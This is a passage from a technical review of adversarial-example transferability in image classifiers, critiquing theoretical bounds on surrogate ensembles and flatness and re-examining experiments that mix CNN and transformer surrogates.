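Here α is any number above 1, γ = α/(α − 1), and β is an upper limit on the loss. H is the Hellinger integral, which compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' parameters with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It equals 1 when they are independent and is larger otherwise.

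Standard learning theory assumes independent samples. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that an average is likely to be close to its expected value, because changing one sample can move the average only slightly. *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures* (Esposito and Mondelli, 2023) extends such results to dependent variables, with a bound that loosens as the Hellinger integral, a measure of the dependence, grows. Yao and colleagues apply this theorem to surrogates instead of data points.

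The bound is vacuous for ensembles of a realistic size. With independent surrogates, α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 13β/√N. The transferability error cannot exceed β, so the attacker would need more than 170 surrogates for the bound to be informative, even with a complexity term of zero. With 37 or fewer surrogates, the square-root term exceeds β for any α and δ.

A loose bound can still point in the right direction, and the paper interprets this one as favouring diverse surrogates, on the grounds that diversity lowers H. The conference slides by Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise pair "independent data" in learning theory with "diverse surrogate models". But independence is not the same as diversity. Networks trained separately on the same data, from different random starting points, are independent draws once the data are fixed, so H is 1 however similar the networks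 are. The paper argues that surrogates are dependent because they tend to classify the same easy images correctly, but independent draws from one population would do that too. Joint training for dissimilar gradients, as in *TRS*, makes the models more diverse but raises H, because it makes their parameters dependent.

An example in the paper's appendix has a related problem. It assumes that f(N) "key" models matter for transfer and that the others are random copies of them. If each model has t possible parameter settings, the paper calculates the part of the square root due to dependence as √(18β² · ln t · f(N)/N), which vanishes as N grows if f(N) grows more slowly than N. But the calculation fixes the f(N) models and lets the others vary freely, which is the reverse of the description. If a few models determine all the rest, nearly every surrogate is redundant and this part does not vanish.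 Even one exact copy makes the expression large. For networks with a million 32-bit parameters, ln t is about 22 million, and it would take some 400 million surrogates to bring the expression below β.

One step of the proof also requires the surrogates to be independent. To introduce the random signs, the proof swaps individual surrogates with members of a second, separately drawn ensemble and treats the expected value as unchanged. This is valid for independent surrogates, but for four copies of one model, the swap reduces the expression to 0.375 times its earlier value. The theorem may still hold for dependent surrogates, since dependence also increases H, but this proof does not establish that.

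Another bound in the appendix replaces complexity with mutual information, which measures how much information the adversarial example contains about the surrogates used to craft it. This captures overfitting more directly, because an image tailored to particular models contains information about them. For dependent surrogates, the bound also includes 2β times the total variation distance between the joint and independent distributions, and adding more surrogates does not necessarily reduce that distance.

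### The experiments with 54 models

Yao and colleagues tested the theory on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). Their six designs were three MLPs with one to three hidden layers and three CNNs with one to three convolutional layers. They trained each design with three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights, for a total of 54 models. The target model was a ResNet-18 trained separately on each dataset.

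In one experiment they ran a momentum attack for 20 steps and recorded the success rate, the loss and the variance of the models' outputs. Success and loss rose steadily on all three datasets, but the variance was about a tenth of the loss and often moved differently. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it rose, then fell. On CIFAR-10 it kept rising for MLPs, while for CNNs it fell under weak weight decay and rose under stronger decay. So success sometimes kept improving while the surrogates' outputs converged.

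In another experiment, with ensembles of up to 18 models, success rose with the number of surrogates. Variance also rose on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it sometimes fell, and it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability. The paper concludes that vulnerability dominates.

That is a fair account of how the loss divides, but it does not settle whether diverse surrogates help. They might lead the search to a better image even if little variance remains on it. The design also cannot isolate the effect of the number of surrogates, because the MLPs were added to the ensemble first and the CNNs afterwards. The target model was a CNN, so the larger ensembles also included models closer to it.

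The evidence on complexity is mixed. In experiments that capped the length of each weight vector, attacks worked best at an intermediate cap. Average accuracy under attack was 92.1% with a cap of 0.1, 77.9% with 1.0 and 80.5% with 5.0. Most of the drop between the first two caps came from the MLP results, which fell from 86% to 59%, while the CNN results fell only from 98% to 97%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, more complex surrogates were better, as weaker weight decay increased attack success, loss and variance together.

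The researchers fine-tuned VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer on ImageNet with a loss that encourages sparse outputs. The overall size of the weights fell by 11%, 1% and 21% respectively. They then ran three attacks on five models outside the ensemble, and the success rate improved in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. But the baseline was the original networks, so the additional training or the new loss could also explain the gain, not only the smaller weights.

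### Less similar to what?

Preferring less gradient similarity, as Yao and colleagues read into earlier theory, makes sense only for r. With s fixed, a lower r improves the average, whereas *TRS* links a lower s to less transfer.

Evidence on s favours similarity. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models under certain losses, transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are. It also reports a search of the Rashomon set, the models that perform almost equally well on a task, for the one that performed best on adversarial data. The stronger the attack, the less the chosen model resembled the original best model.

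If the surrogates and the target model are independent draws from the same population, as Yao and colleagues assume, a surrogate resembles the target model on average as much as it resembles another surrogate, so s = r. With four surrogates, the cosine between their average gradient and the target model's gradient is 0.18 when s and r are both 0.1, and 0.63 when both are 0.5. Under this assumption, transfer is worse when the population's gradients are less similar. A low r helps an attacker only if the surrogates differ more from one another without differing more from the target model.

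Lowering r can help small ensembles only modestly. With four surrogates at r = 0.1, halving r improves the average only if s falls by less than 6%. If the near-zero cosines that Liu and colleagues measured were 0.02, reducing r to zero would improve the average by 3%, whereas doubling s would double it. This geometry describes a single step, and gradients change as the attack alters the image, but it gives little reason to choose surrogates for disagreement alone.

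### When the target model comes from another family

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues extend the sampling theory to different architectures by redefining the population, for instance as all models with low error. The bound has the same form, but an attacker who has only CNNs has not sampled from that population.

Write L_S for the expected loss over the kind of model that the attacker samples and L_T for the loss on the target model. On any image,

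|L_T − L_E| ≤ |L_T − L_S| + |L_S − L_E|

Adding surrogates reduces only the last term. Suppose half the models an attacker might face are CNNs and half are transformers, and an image has an average loss of 0.9 on CNNs and 0.3 on transformers. Its population risk is 0.6, but if the attacker keeps adding only CNNs to the ensemble, the ensemble loss settles at 0.9 and the attack becomes very good at finding images that fool CNNs.

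By this argument, a mixed ensemble represents the possible target models better, which is a reason to mix architecture families regardless of how much the surrogates disagree. It also implies that an attacker who knew the target was a transformer should use only transformers, if they attacked equally well. For a family that no surrogate represents, the theory gives no bound on |L_T − L_S|, and the attacker cannot measure it. In the ImageNet test, where the surrogates were two CNNs and the hybrid Visformer, the momentum attack with the original networks fooled the CNN MobileNetV2 76.8% of the time and the plain vision transformer 37.3%.

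## Theory of flat shared optima of the ensemble loss

In the sampling theory, the only thing that matters about an adversarial example is its average loss on the surrogates. In their common weakness argument, Chen and colleagues also consider the shape of each model's loss around the example.

### From average loss to curvature and distance

The derivation reverses the sign of the loss, so here the attacker always wants a low value. For an untargeted attack, L_i(x) is the logarithm of the probability that model i gives the true label on image x. Let p_i be the optimum of L_i nearest to x, and let H_i be the Hessian of L_i at p_i. A second-order Taylor expansion around p_i gives

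L_i(x) ≈ L_i(p_i) + ½ (x − p_i)ᵀ H_i (x − p_i)

This expression has no first-order term because the gradient is zero at an optimum. The attacker wants its average to be low over every model they might face, including unseen ones.

The first term is each model's loss at its own optimum. Chen and colleagues set it aside, arguing that a network's local optima are nearly as good as its global one. The results they cite concern training, which optimizes the weights on fixed images, and do not establish the same for optimizing an image with the weights fixed.

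That leaves the quadratic term. For each model it is at most ‖H_i‖ · ‖x − p_i‖², where ‖H_i‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The first theorem averages over models and separates the two factors:

E[(x − p_i)ᵀ H_i (x − p_i)] ≤ E[‖H_i‖] · E[‖x − p_i‖²]

The first factor is small if the models' losses are flat, and the second is small if x is close to each model's optimum. A common weakness is a point where both are small. The definition gives no cut-off for "small", so whether a point is a common weakness is a matter of degree.

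### A one-dimensional example

Suppose two surrogates have losses ½h·x² and ½h·(x − 2)², with optima at 0 and 2 and the same curvature h. Their average is lowest at x = 1 for any h, so the adversarial example is x = 1. Suppose an unseen model has the same curvature but its optimum is at 3, a distance of 2 from the example. Its loss at x = 1 is then ½h·2² = 2h above its minimum, which is 8 if h = 4 and 2 if h = 1. If the attack works whenever this excess is below 3, the example transfers only in the flatter case, h = 1.

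Bringing the optima closer together can also reduce the excess. If the unseen model's optimum is at 2 instead of 3, the excess with curvature 4 is also 2, because halving the distance reduces the excess as much as dividing the curvature by four.

The excess loss on the unseen model depends on that model's curvature. If its curvature is 4, the excess at a distance of 2 is 8, even if the surrogates' curvature is 1. An attacker who flattens the surrogates' losses therefore assumes, as in the sampling theory, that the surrogates represent the unseen model.

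Chen and colleagues support that assumption for closeness with a further theorem. They assume that the surrogates come from the same population as the target model, and that the models' optima have a Gaussian distribution around a common centre. A wider scatter among the surrogates' optima is then evidence of a wider scatter in the population, but this evidence is weak when there are few surrogates. With six, as in their main experiment, one example's scatter must be about five times another's to pass the theorem's test at the 5% level.

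### How an attack pursues flatness

Minimising the Hessian norm directly would require third derivatives, which are too expensive to compute for images. The attack uses a min-max objective instead:

minimise over x the value of: max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ r of [L(x + δ) − L(x)]

The maximum selects the image on which the attack does worst among those whose colour values are all within r of x's. The minimisation then moves x to where even that image is not much worse. At the bottom of a one-dimensional well with curvature h, the objective equals ½hr², so minimising it favours wells with low curvature. On a slope, the objective is roughly r times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so it also penalises steepness.

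L in this objective is the loss of the whole ensemble, whereas the theorem uses the curvature of each model separately. The difference matters because the members' gradients can cancel. Two surrogates with slopes of 1 and −1 have a flat average loss, although neither loss is flat. Orthogonal gradients partly cancel. An ensemble whose members disagree can therefore seem flatter than any of them, and an experiment that measures only the flatness of the ensemble loss cannot separate the members' flatness from their disagreement.

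### How an attack pursues closeness

Finding every surrogate's nearest optimum at every step would also be expensive, so the second theorem bounds the distances using gradients. Let g_i be surrogate i's gradient at x. If the quadratic expansion is exact, g_i = H_i(x − p_i), and therefore x − p_i = H_i⁻¹g_i. With M as the largest ‖H_i⁻¹‖² among n surrogates, the average squared distance satisfies

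(1/n) Σ‖x − p_i‖² ≤ (M/n) Σ‖g_i‖² = (M/n) · [‖Σg_i‖² − 2 Σ_{i<j} g_i·g_j]

The proof then sets the sum of the gradients to zero, because x minimises the ensemble loss. This leaves only the dot products, with a minus sign, so the theorem implies that they should be larger.

The attack does this by updating the image with one surrogate at a time. After a small step of size β against g₁, the second surrogate's gradient is about g₂ − βH₂g₁. Averaged over both orders, the two steps include an extra movement of ½β²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), and the bracketed sum is the gradient of g₁·g₂. So these alternating updates push the image towards points where the gradients agree, in addition to lowering each loss. The gradients of different networks vary greatly in length, so Chen and colleagues normalise them, which makes the attack favour a higher cosine instead of a higher dot product.

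### When curvature and distance rise together

The product in the first theorem is an upper bound only if curvature and squared distance are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. For example, if two models have curvatures 1 and 9 and squared distances 1 and 9, respectively, the average of the products is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, but the product of the averages is only 5 × 5 = 25. If the distances are swapped, so that the model with curvature 9 is the closer one, the average of the products is 9 and the bound holds.

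Chen and colleagues assume zero covariance between the two factors because one describes the shape of the loss and the other describes how far it is shifted. The theorem states this condition for curvature and distance, but its proof requires it for curvature and squared distance. Three models with curvatures 10, 1 and 10 at distances 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the stated condition, yet their average product of curvature and squared distance is 34.7, which exceeds the ceiling of 32.7.

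The covariance could well be negative in real networks. For a loss like sin(kx), the curvature at each optimum grows as k², while the squared distance between optima shrinks as 1/k². The ceiling holds when the covariance is negative, but flat optima and close optima are then conflicting aims, because stretching the landscape to flatten it also moves the optima further apart.

The expansion has a more basic problem with untargeted attacks on ReLU networks such as ResNet. These networks divide image space into regions, and their logits are linear within each one. Inside a region, the log-probability of the true label never curves upwards, so it cannot have the kind of minimum that the expansion assumes. Minima occur only where the loss has no curvature or at the kinks between regions, where it has no Hessian. A quadratic may still approximate the loss across many regions, but its curvature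 then reflects the kinks and not the second derivatives at any point.

### When the gradients do not sum to zero

The perturbation budget can stop the search before it reaches a minimum. Suppose two surrogates both have curvature 1 and an optimum at 2, but the budget only allows x up to 1. The best permitted image is x = 1, where both gradients are −1, so their sum is −2 instead of zero. The closeness theorem then gives an impossible upper bound of −1 on the average squared distance, which is actually 1.

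Restoring the missing term corrects the result but removes the argument for aligning gradients. The full right-hand side is (M/n) Σ‖g_i‖², which depends on the gradients' lengths and not their directions. If the gradients really do sum to zero, raising their dot products only shortens them. Cosine similarity is not tied to length in this way, because two gradients that cancel always have a cosine of −1, whatever their length. The theorem therefore supports looking for points where every surrogate's gradient is short. Aligned gradients may still help transfer, but the proof doesn't establish that they do.

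The reported measurements suggest that the gradients don't cancel in practice. The average cosine between the surrogates' gradients was 0.185 on examples from the standard momentum attack and 0.193 on those from the common weakness attack. Six gradients of equal length that sum to zero would have an average cosine of −0.2, or 0 if the average includes each gradient's cosine with itself.

The constant M creates a further tension between the two aims, because flattening the loss weakens the bound on closeness. M contains the inverse of the Hessian, and in one dimension reducing the curvature from 4 to 1 multiplies M by 16. Where the loss is flat, a small gradient is only weak evidence that the optimum is close. In many dimensions, there is no bound at all if the loss has no curvature in some direction, because the Hessian then has no inverse. This is the case within one linear region of a ReLU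 network with 1,000 labels, where the loss curves in at most 999 independent directions out of about 150,000.

### Flatness as one term among several

Researchers reported that flat regions helped transfer before they had a theory to explain why. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both list the lack of a theory as a limitation. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to provide one and concluded that flatness does not guarantee better transfer.

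Their analysis covers untargeted attacks with one surrogate F and one target model G, and uses the ordinary sign, so the attacker wants a high loss. They split the loss on the target model in two:

L_G(x′) = L_F(x′) + D(x′)

The first part, local effectiveness, is the adversarial example's loss on the surrogate F. The second, the transfer-related loss D, is the change in that loss when the example is applied to the target model G instead. D is normally negative because the attack tuned the example to F. If D is close to zero, an example that works well on F also works well on G.

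For a small perturbation δ, the theorem bounds the average of D² over images:

E[D(x′)²] ≤ E[D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖²] + (1 + C) · E[‖δ‖²‖∇L_F(x′)‖²] + 2 · E[‖δ‖² Σ_j |∂²L_F(x′)/∂x_j²|]

C lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how natural images are distributed. The first expectation measures how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on the clean image. The second contains the squared length of the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example, and the third contains the surrogate's curvature along each colour value.

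Fan and colleagues use "flatness" to mean a small gradient, which affects only the second expectation. They use sin(x²) to show that minimising the slope need not minimise the slope and curvature together. At x ≈ 1.25, the function's slope is zero, but its second derivative has a magnitude of about 6.3.

The inference from this bound to real attacks is less secure. A high upper bound on D² allows a large drop in loss but doesn't imply one, so an example with a small gradient and high curvature may still transfer. The claim that flatness is insufficient is still true, but for the simpler reason that a target model can differ from the surrogate in any way, as the unseen model with curvature 4 did above.

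The upper bound is also likely to be high at ordinary perturbation budgets. At 16/255, ‖δ‖² can reach about 590, and it multiplies the gradients and the curvature. The theorem assumes a small perturbation, which hardly fits that case.

Its assumption of a ReLU surrogate also weakens the sin(x²) illustration. Within a linear region, the second derivatives of the loss shrink to zero as the network becomes certain of a wrong label, but the gradient generally does not. For a strong attack, the curvature term at the adversarial example may therefore be negligible, and the attacker would be able to improve only the gradient term.

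Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound for the loss on the target model, L_G² ≥ |L_F² − K|, where K is the right-hand side of the main bound. This doesn't follow. If the loss is 10 on the surrogate and 5 on the target model, D² is 25. If K is also 25, the formula gives 25 ≥ 75, which is false. For a single image with D² ≤ K, the valid bound is L_G ≥ L_F − √K, which gives L_G ≥ 5 in this example.

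### Where the two theories conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement about flatness comes from different definitions. Chen and colleagues use "flatness" to mean low curvature, which Fan and colleagues count as a separate term. Low curvature lowers both bounds. The attacks are also similar, since Fan and colleagues penalise the average gradient length in a box around the adversarial example. That average is small only if the loss stays nearly level throughout the box, and then the min-max objective is small too.

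The theories conflict over whether an attacker can reduce the mismatch between models by choosing a better point. In the common weakness argument, the distances to the models' optima depend on where the search ends. In the other bound, the models, the clean image and the size of the perturbation fix the mismatch term before the search begins. The theories therefore differ on two adversarial examples that have equal ensemble loss, gradient length and curvature, but one of which is closer to every surrogate's own optimum. The closer one should transfer better under the common weakness argument, while both should transfer equally well under the other bound.

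They also lead to different advice on surrogates. Fan and colleagues infer that a surrogate needs only to match the target model's predictions on clean images, which would make architecture unimportant. But their bound also contains ‖∇D(x)‖², the squared difference between the two models' gradients, which they expect to be small when the predictions match. The networks that Liu and colleagues compared all classified the test images correctly, yet their gradients were nearly orthogonal. The squared difference between such gradients is close to the sum of their squared lengths, so matching predictions didn't make it small. Chen and colleagues instead expect a surrogate that resembles the target model to help, because its optimum is likely to be near the target's.

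### A later bound that includes both

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, combine flatness and model differences in a single bound. They return to the convention that the attacker wants a low loss. Let R_T(x) be the average loss over possible target models, and R_S(x) the average over the K surrogates in use. Their main theorem has the form

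R_T(x) ≤ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of R_S(x + e) + D/c₁ + c₂r + confidence term

The maximum is the ensemble loss at the worst point within a distance ρ, so it is high at a sharp minimum. D now measures the discrepancy between the population the surrogates were drawn from and the population of target models. The number r is an upper bound on the example's average loss over the surrogates' population, and the constants c₁ and c₂ set the trade-off between the terms. Zheng and colleagues conclude that flatness alone is insufficient. They say that both the common weakness attack and the attack of Fan and colleagues flatten the surrogates' loss but do not address the discrepancy D.

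That criticism is fair, but the new bound gives no usable guarantee either. In its simplest form, D is the largest difference between the two populations' average losses on any example that works against the surrogates. The theorem then means only that the gap on one such example is no larger than the largest gap among them. D plays the same role as the gap |L_T − L_S| in the sampling theory, and an attacker cannot calculate either one.

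The confidence term is very large for realistic ensembles. Leaving out some smaller parts, it is

√( d · ln(1 + γ²/ρ²) / (4(K − 1)) )

where d is the number of colour values and γ is the perturbation budget. For a 224 by 224 image and four surrogates, with ρ equal to γ, this comes to about 93, although the loss itself lies between 0 and 1. It would take some 26,000 surrogates to bring the term below 1. A larger ρ reduces it, but the ensemble loss must then stay low over a wider area.

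Zheng and colleagues also use the theory to argue for diverse surrogates. One version of their discrepancy, evaluated at the adversarial example itself, equals Δ²/V. Here Δ is the difference between the two populations' average losses, and V is the variance of the loss among surrogates. More variance makes this smaller, and the paper takes that as a reason to encourage it. But the same version requires c₂ to be at least c₁V/(4m), where m is the surrogates' average loss. With r equal to m, the total penalty is

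Δ²/(c₁V) + c₁V/4

and the best choice of c₁ reduces this to the absolute value of Δ. V cancels out, so variance brings no benefit in the bound unless the extra diversity also makes the surrogates' average loss closer to that of the target models.

They advise drawing surrogates from four groups: CNNs and metaformers (a broad class that includes transformers), each in ordinary and adversarially trained versions. As with mixed ensembles in the sampling theory, this is likely to reduce Δ only if the target model could come from several of these groups.

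## Experiments that vary the architectures in the ensemble

A mixed ensemble could transfer better through coverage, where one member happens to resemble the target model, or through diversity among its members. Diversity should help even against a target that resembles none of the members. An attacker who relies on coverage has to guess the target's design. To separate the two effects, an experiment must keep the attack fixed, change the members, and report success on each target model individually.

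### Transfer between CNNs and transformers

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer between single models. Their ImageNet test used three vision transformers, two ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs pre-trained on a larger collection, ImageNet-21K. For each pair they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, ran three attacks with a budget of about 16/255, and kept the highest of the three success rates. Averaged within each group, the results were:

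| Surrogate | Success on transformers | Success on BiT models | Success on ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 59% | 33% | 37% |
| BiT | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| ResNet | 24% | 40% | 88% |

Adversarial examples built on transformers fooled CNNs 35% of the time on average, about twice the rate at which examples built on CNNs fooled transformers (17%). *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found the same asymmetry with a one-step attack. The paper suggests that examples built on transformers transfer better because transformers rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns.

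Architecture family does not explain all the results in the table, though. Examples built on BiT models fooled other BiT models less often than examples built on ResNets did. Input size also mattered. Examples built on the smaller transformer ViT-B fooled the larger ViT-L 89.1% of the time when ViT-L took images 224 pixels wide, but only 39.6% of the time when it took images 512 pixels wide.

Pre-training may matter as much as architecture family. In a parallel test on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on ViT-L fooled the smaller BiT model 42.5% of the time, while those made on the conventional ResNet-164 fooled it only 22.3%. The transformer was the better surrogate for this CNN, perhaps because ViT-L and BiT had the same kind of large-scale pre-training. The models also differed in accuracy, ranging from 74.5% to 85.4% on ImageNet. Mahmood and colleagues therefore measured how well these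 particular models transfer and did not isolate the effect of architecture.

Recent work finds the same asymmetry, but better attacks have raised success rates in both directions. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), every attack transferred much worse from Inception-v3 to the transformer ViT-B/16 than in the opposite direction. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) changes how a surrogate transformer processes the image during the attack. With ViT-B as the only surrogate, this raised average success on six CNNs from 50.9% to 84.3%.

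*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests the harder direction, from a convolutional surrogate to a vision transformer. Its attack changes the compressed code from which a generative network rebuilds the image, rather than the pixels directly. This favours smooth, low-frequency changes. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the attack fooled ViT-B/16 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the best earlier attack in the same test. In 2021, the rate for the same pair of architectures was 23.8%.

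*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than ordinary ones, both within an architecture family and between CNNs and transformers. An experiment that swaps a CNN for a transformer can therefore isolate the effect of architecture only if it keeps the attack and the training the same.

### Which design features predict transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, came closer to those conditions. They compared 69 ImageNet classifiers, all with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They left out models trained on extra data or by imitating another model, and those with unusually small or large inputs. For each pair they built adversarial examples on both models with a budget of 8/255 and tried each set on the other model. Their similarity score is

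SAT(A, B) = log of the average of the two success rates, in per cent

Assuming the logarithm is natural, the score is 4.6 if every example fools the other model. The researchers also compared differently trained versions of ResNet-50 and of the small transformer ViT-S. Versions with different training regimes also had different random starting points and settings, so the rows of the table below do not isolate the effect of each change. The percentages convert the average scores back to typical success rates.

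| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (average over all 69 models) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that designing a new architecture produces more diversity than retraining an old one, but they acknowledge that the last row also includes differences in training. Changing only the training regime accounts for 64% of the drop in the score from the first row to the last for ResNet-50, and 52% for ViT-S. These percentages may overstate how much training separates the 69 models, because the regimes tested included self-supervision and other unusual methods.

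The researchers described each architecture by 13 components and fitted a model that predicts how similar two networks are from the components in which they differ. The basic type of network (CNN, transformer or MLP-Mixer, which mixes patches without attention) was the strongest predictor. The network's first layer and its input resolution mattered about as much as its normalisation, its activation function or the presence of attention. Depthwise convolution, a form of convolution that needs less computation, made hardly any difference.

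When the researchers sorted the models into ten clusters by similarity, the clusters did not match the usual architecture families. The CNN ConvNeXt-T was in the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T, and both begin by splitting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Two networks without attention, ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, were grouped with the plain transformers, which use 16 by 16 patches. The transformers PiT and Visformer were in a third cluster. Consistent with these clusters, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that transformer surrogates had higher average success than CNNs on a group of target models that included MLP-Mixer and ResMLP.

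These clusters indicate which surrogates are likely to resemble a given target model, but not how several surrogates work together in an attack. The score also averages transfer in both directions between two models, which hides the advantage of transformers as surrogates. The paper tests ensembles only for classifying clean images. In that test, drawing five models from five different clusters rather than all from one increased the reduction in error from 12.6% to 14.1%. This does not show that attacks made with a diverse ensemble transfer better.

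### How NAMEA combines the two families

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix of architecture families in an attack ensemble. Its attack, NAMEA, is based on the idea that CNNs and transformers rely on different parts of an image. It locates these parts with Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that most support a model's label. Both families have such "attention areas", even though CNNs have no self-attention.

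The attack keeps two working copies of the image. In each inner loop it draws one surrogate at random and moves the first copy along that surrogate's gradient. On the second copy it fills the surrogate's attention area with random noise, so that the gradient has to come from the rest of the picture. It also strengthens the gradients from the middle layers of CNNs and weakens the smallest gradient channels of transformers. After 16 loops with four surrogates, it combines the two gradients as

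g = g_attention + g_non-attention ⊙ M

where M is 1 outside the attention area and 0 inside it, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The attack takes one step along the sign of g, then starts the loops again, for ten steps in all.

As the equations define them, both gradients in the formula come from the surrogate drawn in the last loop. The other surrogates influence the result because they have already moved the two copies, so the method combines CNNs and transformers in sequence rather than averaging their gradients.

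The evidence that the two families complement each other is limited. Zou and colleagues hid ResNet-18's attention area and found that accuracy fell by up to 30% on CNNs but by no more than 10% on transformers. This fits their idea, but transformers may just tolerate hidden regions better. Hiding a transformer's attention area and testing CNNs would help distinguish the two explanations.

Removing the gradient from the non-attention areas reduced average success by 9.2 percentage points. But it made almost no difference whether the surrogates used for the first and second copies came from the same family or different ones. The researchers attribute this to the random draws, which expose the image to every surrogate either way.

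### Changing the mix of CNNs and transformers

The main ensemble had two small transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T, and two CNNs, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. The researchers made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested them on nine transformers and eight CNNs. With a basic iterative attack, averaging the surrogates' outputs fooled the transformers 20.3% of the time and the CNNs 27.6%. NAMEA raised these rates to 46.7% and 51.0% with the same four surrogates.

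They then varied the models in the ensemble, using NAMEA throughout. Of the two single-family ensembles in the table, one appears to combine the three CNNs used in the other rows, and the other the three transformers.

| CNN members | Transformer members | Success on transformers | Success on CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | DeiT-T | 20.8% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-101 | none | 13.4% | 41.8% |
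| ResNet-18, Inception-v3 | DeiT-T | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18 | DeiT-T, ViT-T | 37.9% | 41.8% |
| none | DeiT-T, ViT-T, Swin-T | 41.1% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-101 | DeiT-T | 34.3% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3 | DeiT-T, ViT-T | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18 | DeiT-T, ViT-T, Swin-T | 52.1% | 48.4% |

In ensembles of four models, going from one transformer to three raised attack success on transformers by 17.8 points and lowered it on CNNs by 5.7. In ensembles of three, success on CNNs was the same with one CNN as with three, and fell sharply only with none.

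The transformer-only ensemble's results on the two families of target model, 41.1% and 26.6%, differ starkly, although Zou and colleagues say they do not. Their conclusion that perturbations built on transformers transfer better than those built on CNNs is better supported. The transformer-only ensemble fooled CNNs about twice as often as the CNN-only ensemble fooled transformers, which is close to the ratio for single models in 2021.

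### Diversity or coverage?

Much of the benefit of adding transformers comes from coverage. Take the three-member ensemble in which ViT-T replaces Inception-v3. Average success on transformers rises by 9.5 points, but the gain is very uneven:

| Target model | With Inception-v3 | With ViT-T instead |
|---|---|---|
| ConViT-B | 38.8% | 56.6% |
| DeiT-B | 37.1% | 54.4% |
| Visformer-S | 25.8% | 28.6% |
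| PiT-B | 16.3% | 18.3% |
| Swin-B | 12.5% | 16.4% |

The clusters in Hwang and colleagues' work fit this pattern. ConViT-B and DeiT-B are in the same cluster as the small plain transformers, while Visformer-S, PiT-B and the Swin model they tested are in other clusters. ViT-T mainly helped against models with similar architectures, so "transformer" is too broad a category to predict what a new member will add.

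Swin-T had a similar effect. When it replaced Inception-v3 in the four-member ensemble, success on its larger relative Swin-B rose from 21.8% to 56.1%. Average success on the other eight transformers rose only from 49.8% to 51.6%, so Swin-B accounts for about 70% of the apparent gain on transformers.

The result also depends on the attack. Zou and colleagues made the same swap with four other ensemble attacks. With three of them (SVRE, AdaEA and SMER), success rates against the eight other transformers rose by about 6 to 8 points, more than with NAMEA. With Chen and colleagues' common weakness attack, the success rate against Swin-B rose from 11.7% to 49.3%, but rates against the others fell by about 7 points on average. Adding a new kind of transformer can therefore improve transfer to related models while reducing transfer to others.

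Some comparisons suggest that mixing architectures has a benefit beyond coverage. Replacing BiT-101 with the transformer DeiT-T in the CNN-only ensemble raised success on CNNs from 41.8% to 43.3%, so the transformer was at least as useful against CNNs as the CNN it replaced. But BiT-101 may be an unusually poor surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with a smaller BiT model fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time.

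A test in the other direction was inconclusive. Replacing Swin-T with ResNet-18 in the transformer-only ensemble barely changed NAMEA's average success on transformers other than Swin-B, which was 40.5% compared with 40.0%. For the four other attacks, the change in that average ranged from a 6-point loss to a 6-point gain. If diversity between families reliably helped, the mixed ensemble should have done better more consistently.

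Adding Inception-v3, a CNN, to ResNet-18, DeiT-T and ViT-T raised success on transformers from 37.9% to 46.7%. This was the largest gain on targets of a different architecture type from the added model. But the ensemble also grew from three models to four, and the number of inner loops rose from 12 to 16, so the attack used more computation as well as another model. Adding a transformer similar to DeiT-T and ViT-T as the fourth model instead would have been a useful control.

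The effects of coverage and size are also hard to separate in the larger ensembles. With a stronger base attack, NAMEA's average success rate over all 17 target models was 80.4% with four surrogates, 90.4% with six and 95.2% with eight. With plain averaging of the surrogates' outputs, the rate rose from 56.4% to 66.4% and 72.0%. The six-member ensemble added BiT-101 and Swin-T, which have close relatives among the targets. The eight-member ensemble also added DenseNet-121, which has two such relatives, and ConViT-B, which is itself a target, so that ensemble's result on ConViT-B does not measure transfer.

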